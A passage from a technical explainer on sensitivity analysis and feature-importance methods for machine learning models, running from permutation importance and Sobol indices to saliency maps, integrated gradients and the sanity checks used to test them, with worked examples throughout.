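$$\text{mean}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(\mathbf{x}_i), \qquad \text{RMS}_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(\mathbf{x}_i)\right)^2}$$

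For the example function, the mean derivatives over all possible inputs are 1, 0 and 0. The derivative $3x_3$ is positive as often as negative, so the effects of $x_2$ cancel. Squaring removes the signs, and the root mean squares are 1, 1.73 and 1.73.

Similar cancellation happens with real data. Pizarroso and colleagues trained a network to predict daily electricity demand in Madrid from the temperature and the type of day. In winter, a warmer day reduces demand because people need less heating, while in summer it increases demand because they use more air conditioning. The derivative with respect to temperature is therefore negative in winter and positive in summer, and averaging it over the year would hide much of temperature's effect.

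Pizarroso and colleagues suggest reading the mean and standard deviation together. If both are near 0, the feature has no effect. If only the standard deviation is near 0, the effect is a straight line. If the standard deviation is clearly above 0, they infer a nonlinear relationship. In their test on data generated by $Y = X_1^2 - 0.5X_2$ plus a little noise, with an irrelevant third feature, these rules described all three features correctly. But the rules can't distinguish a curve from an interaction. In the example function, the derivative for $x_2$ has a standard deviation of 1.73, although the output is a straight line in $x_2$ for any fixed value of $x_3$.

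Averaging over the data also doesn't help if the output changes only where there are no cases. Suppose a model refuses everyone under 25 and the bank's records contain nobody aged between 24 and 26. The derivative with respect to age is 0 for every person in the records, even though age determines the decision. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, raise this problem for methods that use only small changes around existing cases.

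### Shuffling a feature

Permutation importance, which Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests, makes larger changes. The analyst measures the model's error on a dataset, shuffles one column and measures the error again. If the column is income, each applicant gets the income of another random applicant and keeps everything else. The importance of feature $j$ is the increase in average error:

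$$VI_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L\big(y_i, f(\mathbf{x}_i^{\pi,j})\big) - L\big(y_i, f(\mathbf{x}_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_i$ is the true outcome, $\mathbf{x}_i^{\pi,j}$ is case $i$ after the shuffle, and $L$ is a measure of error, such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome.

Suppose the outcomes come from the example function and the model has learned it perfectly, so its error before shuffling is 0. Shuffling $x_1$ changes the output by the difference between two random values of $x_1$, and the average square of that difference is 2/3. For $x_2$, the difference is multiplied by $3x_3$, so the average square is $9 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} = 2$. The result for $x_3$ is also 2. The interaction now affects the scores of both $x_2$ and $x_3$, but the three scores don't show that these two features act together.

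The method works for any model, including trees, and needs no retraining. It needs the true outcomes, however, because it measures how much a feature contributes to accuracy, which isn't always the same as its influence on the output. Suppose the true outcome is $x_1$ but the model predicts $x_1 + x_4$, where $x_4$ is an irrelevant feature. Shuffling $x_4$ changes almost every prediction, but the average error stays about the same because the model adds an irrelevant number either way. The measured importance of $x_4$ is therefore close to 0, even though half the variation in the model's output comes from it.

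### Plotting the average output

None of the scores so far shows the shape of a feature's effect. For a partial dependence plot, the analyst sets a feature to the same value $x$ in every case, averages the outputs, and repeats this for other values:

$$PD_j(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\mathbf{x}_i^{x,j})$$

where $\mathbf{x}_i^{x,j}$ is case $i$ with feature $j$ set to $x$. To plot a loan model against income, the bank would give all its applicants an income of 20,000 and average their scores, then do the same for 21,000, and so on.

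For the example function, the plot for $x_1$ is a straight line from −1 to 1. The plot for $x_2$ is flat at 0, because the average of $3x_2x_3$ over all values of $x_3$ is 0. Individual conditional expectation plots avoid this averaging by drawing a separate line for each case. For $x_2$, these lines have slopes between −3 and 3, so a reader can see that $x_2$ matters and that its effect depends on another feature. Colouring each line by its value of $x_3$ would show that this feature is $x_3$. But with fifty features, a person would have to try many colourings, and interactions among three or more features would be hard to see.

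### Dividing up the variance

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, measure how much of the output's variance comes from each feature and each interaction. If the features are independent, the variance splits into separate parts:

$$V(f) = \sum_i V_i + \sum_{i<j} V_{ij} + \dots + V_{12\dots k}$$

$V_i$ is the part of the variance due to feature $i$ alone, $V_{ij}$ is the part due to the interaction between $i$ and $j$, and so on. For the example function, the variance of $x_1$ is 1/3. The variance of $3x_2x_3$ is $9 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} = 1$, all of it due to the interaction between $x_2$ and $x_3$. The total variance is 4/3.

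The first-order index is the share due to a feature alone:

$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid x_i]\big)}{V(f)}$$

The expression $\mathbb{E}[f \mid x_i]$ is the average output when $x_i$ has a given value. With independent features, this is the partial dependence curve, so the first-order index is large when that curve varies a lot. The indices here are 0.25, 0 and 0, which indicates that the other 75% of the variance comes from interactions.

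The total index also counts every interaction that involves the feature:

$$S_{Ti} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[f \mid \mathbf{x}_{\sim i}]\big)}{V(f)}$$

where $\mathbf{x}_{\sim i}$ stands for all the features except $i$. If we know $x_1$ and $x_3$ but not $x_2$, our best guess of the output is $x_1$, which has a variance of 1/3. The total index of $x_2$ is therefore $1 - \tfrac{1/3}{4/3} = 0.75$. The total indices are 0.25, 0.75 and 0.75, and they add up to more than 1 because the interaction counts towards both $x_2$ and $x_3$.

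The analyst also needs the second-order indices, such as $V_{23}/V(f) = 0.75$, to identify which features interact. According to *A new sample-based algorithms to compute the total sensitivity index* (2017), ten features have 45 pairs, and the full decomposition for $k$ features has $2^k - 1$ terms, or 1,023 for ten. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) advises against estimating indices for interactions among more than two features, because they take too long to compute and are hard to interpret.

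Even all 1,023 terms wouldn't give the direction of an effect. The function $x_1 - 3x_2x_3$ has the same indices as the example function, but at (0, 1, 1) it equals −3, while the example function equals 3.

### What Sobol indices cost

Most models are too complex to work out these variances by hand, so a program estimates them from random cases. It draws two sets, A and B, with $M$ cases each. For each feature, it makes a copy of A with that feature's values taken from B. It then estimates the variance that involves the feature as half the average squared difference between the model's outputs for A and for the copy. Replacing the values this way is almost the same as shuffling the feature's column, as permutation importance does. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, prove that with squared error, independent features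 and a perfect model, permutation importance is exactly twice this variance. In the example, the variances are 1/3, 1 and 1, and the permutation scores are 2/3, 2 and 2.

With $k$ features, the program has to run the model on A, B and $k$ copies, for a total of $M(k+2)$ runs. *Global sensitivity analysis based on Gaussian-process metamodelling for complex biomechanical problems* (2022) gives a total of $M(2k+2)$ runs if the analyst also wants second-order indices. *Metamodel-based sensitivity analysis* (2016) says that an index usually takes between 1,000 and 10,000 runs. How long the runs take depends on the model. With $M$ at 1,000, the digit network with 784 pixels would need 786,000 runs, but each takes only about 13,000 multiplications, so a laptop could finish them quickly.

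Sensitivity analysis can take too long when the simulation is slow. *NNVA* (Hazarika, Li and colleagues, 2019) studied a simulation of yeast cells that had 35 adjustable parameters and took hours per run on a supercomputing cluster. If each run took three hours, the 37,000 runs needed for $M = 1{,}000$ would take over 12 years one after another. *NNVA* instead trained a neural network on 3,000 runs to imitate the simulation and analysed the network.

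Another way to save runs is to estimate the indices from cases that already exist. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) does this only for first-order indices, because total indices need far more cases. On the example function, an analyst who used only this method would get first-order indices of 0.25, 0 and 0, and might discard $x_2$ and $x_3$.

The results for the example function are as follows, with $N$ for the number of cases in the data and $G$ for the number of values plotted per feature:

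| Measure | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Model runs for $k$ features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative at (0, 0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | $k+1$, or one forward and one backward pass |
| Derivative at (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 3 | 3 | $k+1$, or one forward and one backward pass |
| Mean derivative | 1 | 0 | 0 | $N(k+1)$, or $N$ forward and backward passes |
| Root mean square derivative | 1 | 1.73 | 1.73 | $N(k+1)$, or $N$ forward and backward passes |
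| Permutation importance | 0.67 | 2 | 2 | $N(k+1)$ |
| Height of partial dependence curve | 2 | 0 | 0 | $NGk$ |
| First-order Sobol index | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | $M(k+2)$ |
| Total Sobol index | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 | $M(k+2)$ |

The measures that give 0 for $x_2$ either use a single point or average positive and negative effects before taking their magnitude. The root mean square derivative, permutation importance and the total Sobol index detect $x_2$ because they cover many points and square each effect before averaging.

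### How the methods reached neural networks

Ecologists began using neural networks in the 1990s to predict quantities such as the number of trout in a stream, and they wanted to know which measurements of the stream mattered. Most early networks had a single hidden layer between the inputs and the output, so examining the weights seemed like a natural way to find out.

G. David Garson proposed a way to do this in 1991. To get from an input to the output, one has to pass through a hidden unit, so each route has two weights. Garson's method multiplies the two weights on each route, ignores the signs, adds up the products for each input, and scales the results so that they sum to 1. Olden's later variant keeps the signs. If $w_{ih}$ is the weight from input $i$ to hidden unit $h$ and $v_h$ is the weight from that unit to the output, the two scores are

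$$\text{Garson}_i = \frac{\sum_h |w_{ih}v_h|}{\sum_j\sum_h |w_{jh}v_h|}, \qquad \text{Olden}_i = \sum_h w_{ih}v_h$$

Garson's and Olden's methods are sensitivity analysis only in a loose sense, because they don't run the network or change an input. According to a guide on CRAN, the R package archive, Garson's method can't show whether an input raises or lowers the output, and the guide's version handles only networks with one hidden layer and one output. R Documentation's *Variable importance using connection weights* adds that ignoring the signs of the weights can mislead when two routes from an input to the output cancel out. It also warns against comparing Olden's scores between networks.

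Both methods can go wrong even on a tiny network. Suppose input A has a weight of 2 to each of two sigmoid units, and input B has a weight of 1 to the first unit only. The first unit has a weight of 3 to the output and the second has −3. The products for A are 6 and −6, and the only nonzero product for B is 3. Garson's method gives A a score of 0.8 and B a score of 0.2, while Olden's method gives A a score of 0 and B a score of 3. If B is 0, the two units cancel and A has no effect. But if B is 1, raising A from 0 to 2 lowers the output from 0.69 to 0.03, because both units approach their maximum and the difference between them almost disappears. A therefore affects the output only through its interaction with B, which the signed products can't capture.

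In 1994, Jacek Zurada and colleagues used derivatives to find inputs that a network could do without, so that they could remove them and train a smaller network. One of their measures, the root mean square derivative, would detect A's effect in the tiny network, because the derivative with respect to A is −0.32 when A is 0 and B is 1.

Sovan Lek and colleagues developed a profile method in 1996. They moved one input across its range while holding all the others at their minimum, then repeated this with the others at higher levels, such as the 20th percentile and the maximum. For the example function, the profile of $x_2$ slopes down when the other features are at their minimum, is flat when they are in the middle, and slopes up when they are at their maximum. This improves on a single baseline, but the other features all move up together, so the analyst never sees what happens when one is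 high and another is low. The profiles may also describe impossible cases, such as a stream that has the lowest recorded value of everything at once.

Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek (2003) compared methods of both kinds on real ecological data in *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables*. Olden, Joy and Death (2004) objected in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance* that nobody knows the true importance of the variables in real data, so such a comparison can't show which method is right. They trained networks on artificial data with known relationships and compared each method's ranking of the inputs with the true one. The average similarity was 0.92 for the signed weight products and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Garson's method did worst, although ecologists used it more than any other.

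This is good evidence against Garson's method, but weaker evidence for the signed products. The ranking of methods may depend on the relationships in the artificial data, and the signed products fail on the tiny network above. Olden and colleagues also compared each method with the rule behind the data, not with the function the network had learned. If a network had learned to ignore a useful input, a method that correctly reported this would have scored worse.

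### Features that depend on each other

Shuffling one column breaks its connection with all the others. Hooker and Mentch point out that if a dataset records sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column means testing the model on pregnant men. Partial dependence plots have the same problem, as does the standard procedure for Sobol indices, which draws every feature independently. The model wasn't trained on such cases, so its outputs for them can be almost arbitrary.

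Hooker and Mentch tested permutation importance on artificial data. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, and the others had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. When all the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for random forests, neural networks and linear models. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, the ranking was still correct for linear models. But for random forests and neural networks, the first two features ranked above the other three with the same weight, and often above the one with a weight of 1.2.

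To explain this, Hooker and Mentch used a simpler example in which the outcome depends only on $x_1$, but $x_2$ is nearly equal to $x_1$. Suppose both lie between 0 and 1, and a case has the value 0.1 for both. After a shuffle, $x_2$ might be 0.9. The training data contains almost no cases with a low $x_1$ and a high $x_2$, so each tree in the forest puts the case in a leaf with training cases where both features are low or both are high. Some trees therefore predict about 0.1 and others predict much more. The forest's prediction changes, so $x_2$ looks important even though it has no effect on the outcome. With neural networks, the problem is instead that networks trained on similar data disagree widely about such cases. *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023) shows that the importance of an irrelevant feature correlated with a relevant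 one need not shrink to 0 as the test set grows.

Borgonovo and colleagues used the Boston housing data, a standard table of 506 neighbourhoods and their house prices in thousands of dollars, to fit a linear regression that included products of pairs of features. The variance of the prices is about 84, so guessing the average price for every neighbourhood would give a mean squared error of about 84. Shuffling the feature for land zoned for large houses raised the model's error by about 220, but allowing only realistic changes raised it by 0.72. The model was accurate on real neighbourhoods, but products of features can become enormous for combinations that never occur. The researchers found the same problem with SHAP, a popular method that divides a prediction among the features by replacing them in many combinations. To explain a predicted price of 6, SHAP used other predictions, including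 one of about −1,000.

### Realistic changes

One remedy is to shuffle only the part of a feature that the others can't predict. To shuffle income, a bank can train a second model to predict it from age, occupation and the other features, then shuffle the prediction errors among the applicants and add them back to the predictions. A surgeon might get a somewhat higher or lower income, but probably not that of a student. Borgonovo and colleagues found that this could still create cases outside the range of the data, so they converted each feature to a bell-shaped scale first and converted it back afterwards. They prove that the new cases follow the same distribution as the real ones if a Gaussian copula, a particular statistical model, describes how the features depend on each other. Nobody can be sure that it does for a real table. A second method with the same guarantee gave the zoning feature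 an importance of 54 instead of 0.72.

Hooker and Mentch also consider retraining the model without the feature, or with a shuffled version of it, and measuring how much accuracy falls. This avoids impossible cases but requires training a new model for each feature. The fall in accuracy also reflects how well a new model could do without the feature, not how much the existing model uses it.

All these remedies give a low score to features that duplicate each other. If a table contains income in both pounds and dollars, removing either column doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, although removing both might ruin the model. In the ten-feature example, Borgonovo and colleagues calculated that, when only realistic changes are allowed, the correct importance of each of the first two features is 0.167 if they are independent and 0.033 if they have a correlation of 0.9. Their weights in the formula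 are the same in both cases. The larger number measures how much the formula relies on the feature, and the smaller one measures how much information the feature adds to the rest. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing pairs of features together to measure their joint contribution.

The same ambiguity appears in the example function if $x_2$ and $x_3$ are always equal. The function then equals $x_1 + 3x_2^2$ in every case that occurs. The first-order index of $x_2$ rises from 0 to 0.71, because $x_2$ now determines the second term. Its permutation importance rises from 2 to 2.8, partly because permuting creates impossible cases such as $x_2 = 1$ and $x_3 = -1$. If the analyst allows only realistic changes to $x_2$, its importance is 0, because $x_3$ already fixes its value.

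### How large a change to make

The results also depend on the range of values the analyst considers. Suppose $x_1$ in the example function varies between −3 and 3 instead of −1 and 1. Its variance rises from 1/3 to 3, and the total variance becomes 4. The total indices change from 0.25, 0.75 and 0.75 to 0.75, 0.25 and 0.25, so $x_1$ becomes the most important feature even though the function is the same.

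Experts can often set sensible input ranges for a simulation from what they know about the system, as biologists did for each of the 35 parameters of the yeast simulation. For a model trained on data, analysts can use the range in the data, but a few strange values can stretch it. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (Miao and Matveev, 2025) uses a diabetes dataset in which some patients have a skin thickness of 0, presumably because nobody measured it. An analyst who varied skin thickness across the full recorded range would therefore test the network on unrealistic values near 0.

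The right size of change also depends on what the analyst wants to know. An applicant may care what happens if their income rises by 1,000, because that is achievable. A bank checking whether its model relies on income at all should compare the model's outputs across its customers' full range of incomes. In the loan tree, a change of 1,000 does not change the result for an applicant who earns 42,000, although the tree does rely on income.

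### Claims about the model and claims about the world

Miao and Matveev calculated Sobol indices for a small network that predicts diabetes from eight features. They found that glucose level, body mass index and age had the largest effects, and concluded that these are the key factors influencing diabetes. The indices support only the narrower claim that the network's output depends mostly on these features over the range of inputs tested. Doctors diagnose diabetes by high blood glucose, so it is more a sign of the disease than an influence on it.

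They also retrained the network with only four features. With glucose, body mass index, age and insulin, it diagnosed about 80% of test patients correctly, close to the 82.5% it reached with all eight features. With the other four, it was right for about 69%. This shows that the first group carries more information about the diagnosis, which is a claim about the data as well as the network. It doesn't show that changing any of these features would change a patient's health. A sensitivity analysis of the pneumonia network might have shown correctly that asthma lowers the predicted risk, but a hospital that concluded that asthma lowers the actual risk would have made the mistake described earlier.

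Researchers need evidence from outside the model to support a claim about the world. In *Role of some environmental variables in trout abundance models using neural networks*, Lek and colleagues found that elevation had the largest effect on their network's predictions of trout numbers. They compared the network's responses with field observations, found similarities, and took these as a reason to trust the model. This comparison provides better support than the sensitivity results alone, but it is not an experiment.

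A result for one model may not hold for another equally accurate model. For example, if $x_2$ and $x_3$ are always equal, the models $2x_2$, $2x_3$ and $x_2 + x_3$ make the same prediction for every case that occurs, but their derivatives with respect to the two features are (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). Pizarroso and colleagues argue that the derivatives will be the same for any network that predicts the outcome precisely enough, but this can't be true in general when features depend on each other. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed in 2019 that analysts calculate permutation importance for all the models in a Rashomon set and report the range. If the lowest value is well above 0, every model in the set relies on the feature.

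## Why does sensitivity analysis mislead on deep networks?

For networks that classify images, the best-known form of sensitivity analysis is the saliency map. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed such maps for a network that they had trained on 1.2 million photographs to recognise 1,000 classes of objects. The network gives each class a score and predicts the class with the highest one. Write $S_c(I)$ for the score of class $c$ on image $I$. For images very close to a given image $I_0$, the score is approximately a weighted sum of the pixels:

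$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

The weights $w$ are the derivatives of the score at $I_0$. In a linear model, a pixel with a large weight matters a lot for the class, and Simonyan and colleagues read the derivatives the same way. A colour image has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so they used the largest absolute value of the three derivatives as the pixel's brightness in the map.

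Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman expected the bright pixels in their sensitivity maps to lie on the object, and tested this in a 2013 competition for locating objects in photographs. They treated the most sensitive 5% of pixels as part of the object and the least sensitive 30% as background, used colour to assign the rest, and drew a box around the resulting object region. With five guesses per image, they failed on 46.4% of images, while the winner failed on 29.9%. Unlike the winner's network, theirs had not been trained on object locations, yet it still succeeded on more than half the images, so the maps clearly have something to do with the objects.

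However, a map that finds the object isn't necessarily a good explanation. If a network recognises boats partly by the water around them, a correct map should highlight the water, which would lose it points in this competition.

### What would change the score and what produced it

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish between asking what makes an image a car and asking what would make it more or less of a car. Derivatives address only the second question. Take a loan model that gives 2 points for each 10,000 of income and 5 points for having a guarantor. An applicant with an income of 40,000 and no guarantor scores 8. The derivative is 5 for the guarantor and 2 for each 10,000 of income, so the guarantor looks more important. This is useful to an applicant who wants a higher score, but it doesn't explain the current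 score, which came entirely from income.

Schönhof, Werner and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Visualization within an Automated Design Assessment leveraging Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, found this limitation with a network that judges from a 3D design whether a machine could grip a part. They point out that the sensitivity map shows where changes would make the part more or less like the target class, but doesn't explain the classification. A designer who wants to improve the part may prefer this information. But each derivative measures the effect of a tiny change to one small cube of the 3D model, while a designer would normally move a whole edge.

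An obvious fix is to multiply each derivative by the feature's value. In the loan example, this gives 8 for income and 0 for the guarantor. Most image networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Montavon and colleagues show that if such a network has no biases, these products add up exactly to its output.

But Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, warn that multiplying the derivatives by the input can hide features. If black pixels have the value 0, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. The product can also look sharper than it should, because edges in the photograph show up in the map even if the derivatives contain none.

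Montavon and colleagues prefer layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides up the output score itself by passing it backwards through the layers. In one version, each unit divides its share among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their positive contributions. If a unit holds 9 points and two earlier units contributed 2 and 1 to its weighted sum, they receive 6 and 3 points.

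Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, object that LRP can give different results for two networks that have the same output for every input. This is a flaw if the explanation is only meant to show how the output depends on the input, because that is the same for both networks. But if it is meant to show how each network computes its output, the results might reasonably differ.

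### Saturation

Derivatives can also miss a feature that did produce the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1 - x)$$

Suppose a network's output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays there. At $x = 2$ the derivative is 0, so $x$ appears irrelevant, even though the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0. This problem, called saturation, can easily happen when an image contains more evidence than the network needs.

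Even large changes to an input can fail to reveal what a network relies on. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of an image and measured how the network's output changed. Suppose a network detects cars with $1 - \max(0, 1 - x_1 - x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 if the front and back wheels are visible and 0 otherwise. With both wheels visible, the output is 1, and covering either wheel leaves it at 1. The output drops to 0 only when both are covered, so covering one wheel at a time would wrongly suggest that the network uses neither.

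Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients, which start from a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input $x$, averages the derivatives along the way, and multiplies each average by the total change in that feature:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

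In the first example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives $x$ a score of 1. In the car example, each wheel gets 0.5. The scores always add up to the output for the input minus the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. Computing the scores usually takes 20 to 300 backward passes.

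The method has helped find errors. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they need, and found that the word "charles" pushed the network towards yes-or-no answers. In a chemistry network, the method gave several atoms in the same molecule identical scores even though they had different neighbours. This led them to a design flaw that kept the network from using information about the neighbours properly.

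The scores depend on the baseline, however. The example function from the previous section, $x_1 + 3x_2x_3$, equals 3 at (0, 1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0, 0), integrated gradients give 0, 1.5 and 1.5. With a baseline of (0, 1, 0), they give 0, 0 and 3, because $x_2$ no longer changes along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the baseline's output is near 0, but both baselines have an output of 0, so this check doesn't distinguish between them. They also suggest a baseline with no signal, but a black image is a poor choice for the black ball, whose pixels are the same in both images and again get a score of 0.

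Integrated gradients don't reveal interactions either, as Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge. With a baseline of zeros, the function $x_1 + 1.5x_2 + 1.5x_3$, whose features don't interact, has the same scores at (0, 1, 1) as the example function. Complete methods can also divide the same output differently. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (1, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients attribute the whole output to $x_1$, while Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, attribute half to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

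### Noisy derivatives

Saliency maps often look like scattered dots with a faint outline of the object. One possible reason is that a function can have small ripples that hardly affect its value but dominate its derivative. For example, $f(x) = x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ never differs from $x$ by more than 0.01, but its derivative ranges from −9 to 11.

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) calculated the derivatives of networks with random weights at 256 evenly spaced inputs. Each network took a single number as input and had 200 ReLUs in each layer. The derivative changed gradually from one input to the next in a network with one hidden layer, but jumped around like static in one with 24.

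In plain networks, the correlation between the derivatives at two typical inputs is provably $1/2^L$, where $L$ is the number of layers. The derivative is a sum over the routes through the network that pass only through active units. A typical input activates half the units in each layer, and only half of these are also active for the other input. Each layer therefore halves the share of routes that the two inputs have in common. After ten layers, the correlation is about 0.001.

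Two things limit what this implies for saliency maps. The analysis covers networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken during training. Many image networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. With suitable scaling, the correlation then falls much more slowly with depth. Balduzzi and colleagues predict a correlation of 0.7 for typical inputs in one such network with 100 layers.

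Smilkov and colleagues provide some evidence from a trained network. They changed a photograph so slightly that nobody could see the difference and the network still classified it correctly at every step. Even so, the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated strongly along the way. They proposed a method called SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to $n$ copies of the image and averages their maps:

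$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

For the function with ripples, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to many copies of the input and averaging their derivatives gives almost exactly 1. On photographs, Smilkov and colleagues preferred the results with a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 copies.

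They judged the maps by eye, because nobody knows what the correct map looks like. They conjecture that the dots come from meaningless ripples, but acknowledge that the scattered pixels may really be central to the network's decision. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that averaging also makes the map slightly less local, since it then describes the network's behaviour on noisy copies of the image.

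If the noise comes from the network, changing the network should reduce it. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) reports that the structure of the image is much easier to see in the saliency maps of networks trained to resist adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors. This suggests that the dots at least partly reflect real erratic behavior in the network. But retraining doesn't help explain a decision that the old network has already made.

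### Changing the map without changing the prediction

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested how easily saliency maps change. They took 512 photographs that a network classified correctly and altered every pixel slightly, keeping only changes that left the predicted class the same. When they randomly raised or lowered each pixel by 8 (pixel values usually run from 0 to 255), on average less than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels were still in the top 1,000. This was true of maps made with plain derivatives, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT.

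The result is somewhat less bad than it sounds, because two random sets of 1,000 pixels from a 50,000-pixel image would share only about 2% of their pixels. Ghorbani and colleagues also note that the random changes mostly left the overall shape of the maps intact.

Deliberate changes did much more damage. Ghorbani and colleagues repeatedly adjusted the pixels in whichever direction changed the map the most. In one case, the network still recognised a trailer truck, but the map highlighted a cloud above it. Integrated gradients were the hardest to manipulate, though still vulnerable. Someone who wanted to hide a model's reliance on a suspicious part of an image could therefore alter the image so that the map highlighted something else.

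Sensitivity analysis can assign very different importance to features at nearly identical inputs, as with the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$, an example used by Montavon and colleagues. The derivatives with respect to $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 and 0 at (1.01, 1.00), but 0 and 1 at (1.00, 1.01). All the importance moves from one feature to the other, even though the output is the same at both points. LRP avoids this jump in the example because each feature's share of the credit changes gradually.

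A deep network has many such switching points, and a small change to every pixel can push many units across them. Suppose a unit takes 10,000 pixels as input, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the weighted sum increases the sum by 10,000 · 0.01 · 0.01 = 1. In a network with one unit, this would only make the whole map brighter or darker. With many units, some turn on and others off, which changes the ranking of the pixels. Consistent with this, Ghorbani and colleagues found that small images were harder to attack than large ones.

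They defend the saliency map against part of their own criticism. It correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both images, and the maps differ because the network behaves differently there. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) therefore also trains the network on images altered to disturb the map. On handwritten digits, this made the maps more stable and improved how they looked on unaltered images. A doctor who gets two different maps for two indistinguishable scans still has a problem, even if both maps are accurate.

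### Randomising the network

A map can also be stable and sharp while containing almost no information about the network. Adebayo and colleagues developed two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the first, they compared a network's maps before and after replacing its trained weights with random ones. In the second, they compared a normal network's maps with those of a network trained on images with shuffled labels, which had nothing meaningful to learn about the classes. If the maps hardly differ, they can't explain what the network has learned.

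Plain derivatives and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Grad-CAM combines the activations in a late layer into a coarse map, weighting them by derivatives of the class score. Guided backpropagation failed, as did a combination of it with Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation computes derivatives as usual but sets negative values to 0 at each ReLU during the backward pass. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes in an image without a trained network. Smilkov and colleagues had found that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps on some photographs, so a map's appearance is a poor guide to its quality.

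For some other methods, the maps looked similar to a person before and after randomisation, but the ranking of the pixels had changed, so the result depended on how one compared them. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Adebayo and colleagues measured both the correlation between rankings and the similarity of visual structure. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the first test with integrated gradients, and the correlation between rankings fell almost to 0 once the last layer was randomised. It also found that the outcome depends partly on how one draws the random weights. A map that multiplies derivatives by the input can still look the same after randomisation, because the photograph remains visible in it.

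*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of images can distort the tests. If a picture contains only one digit on an empty background, a trained network's map and an edge detector's output will both outline the digit. The study instead used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these, plain derivatives and guided backpropagation both highlighted the relevant object, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network, so the study found no reason in these tests to prefer either method. Still, someone with an ordinary photograph of one object can't learn much from a map that would look the same for an untrained network.

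Passing the tests is also weak evidence for a method. A program that used the network's weights to pick pixels arbitrarily would pass, since changing the weights would completely change its map.

### Removing pixels and retraining

A more direct test is to remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and see how much the network's score falls. Montavon and colleagues did this with a network for handwritten digits, blackening the highest-ranked 4 × 4 patch at each step. The score fell faster with a form of LRP than with sensitivity analysis. But the background of these images is already black. If sensitivity analysis ranks a background patch highly because a new stroke there would change the digit, blackening the patch leaves the score unchanged, even though the derivative was correct.

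Another problem, raised by Sundararajan and colleagues, is that the score may fall simply because the network has never seen an image with black patches. Sara Hooker and colleagues tried to avoid this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They replaced the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, then trained a new network from scratch. If the pixels were important, the new network should be much less accurate than the original.

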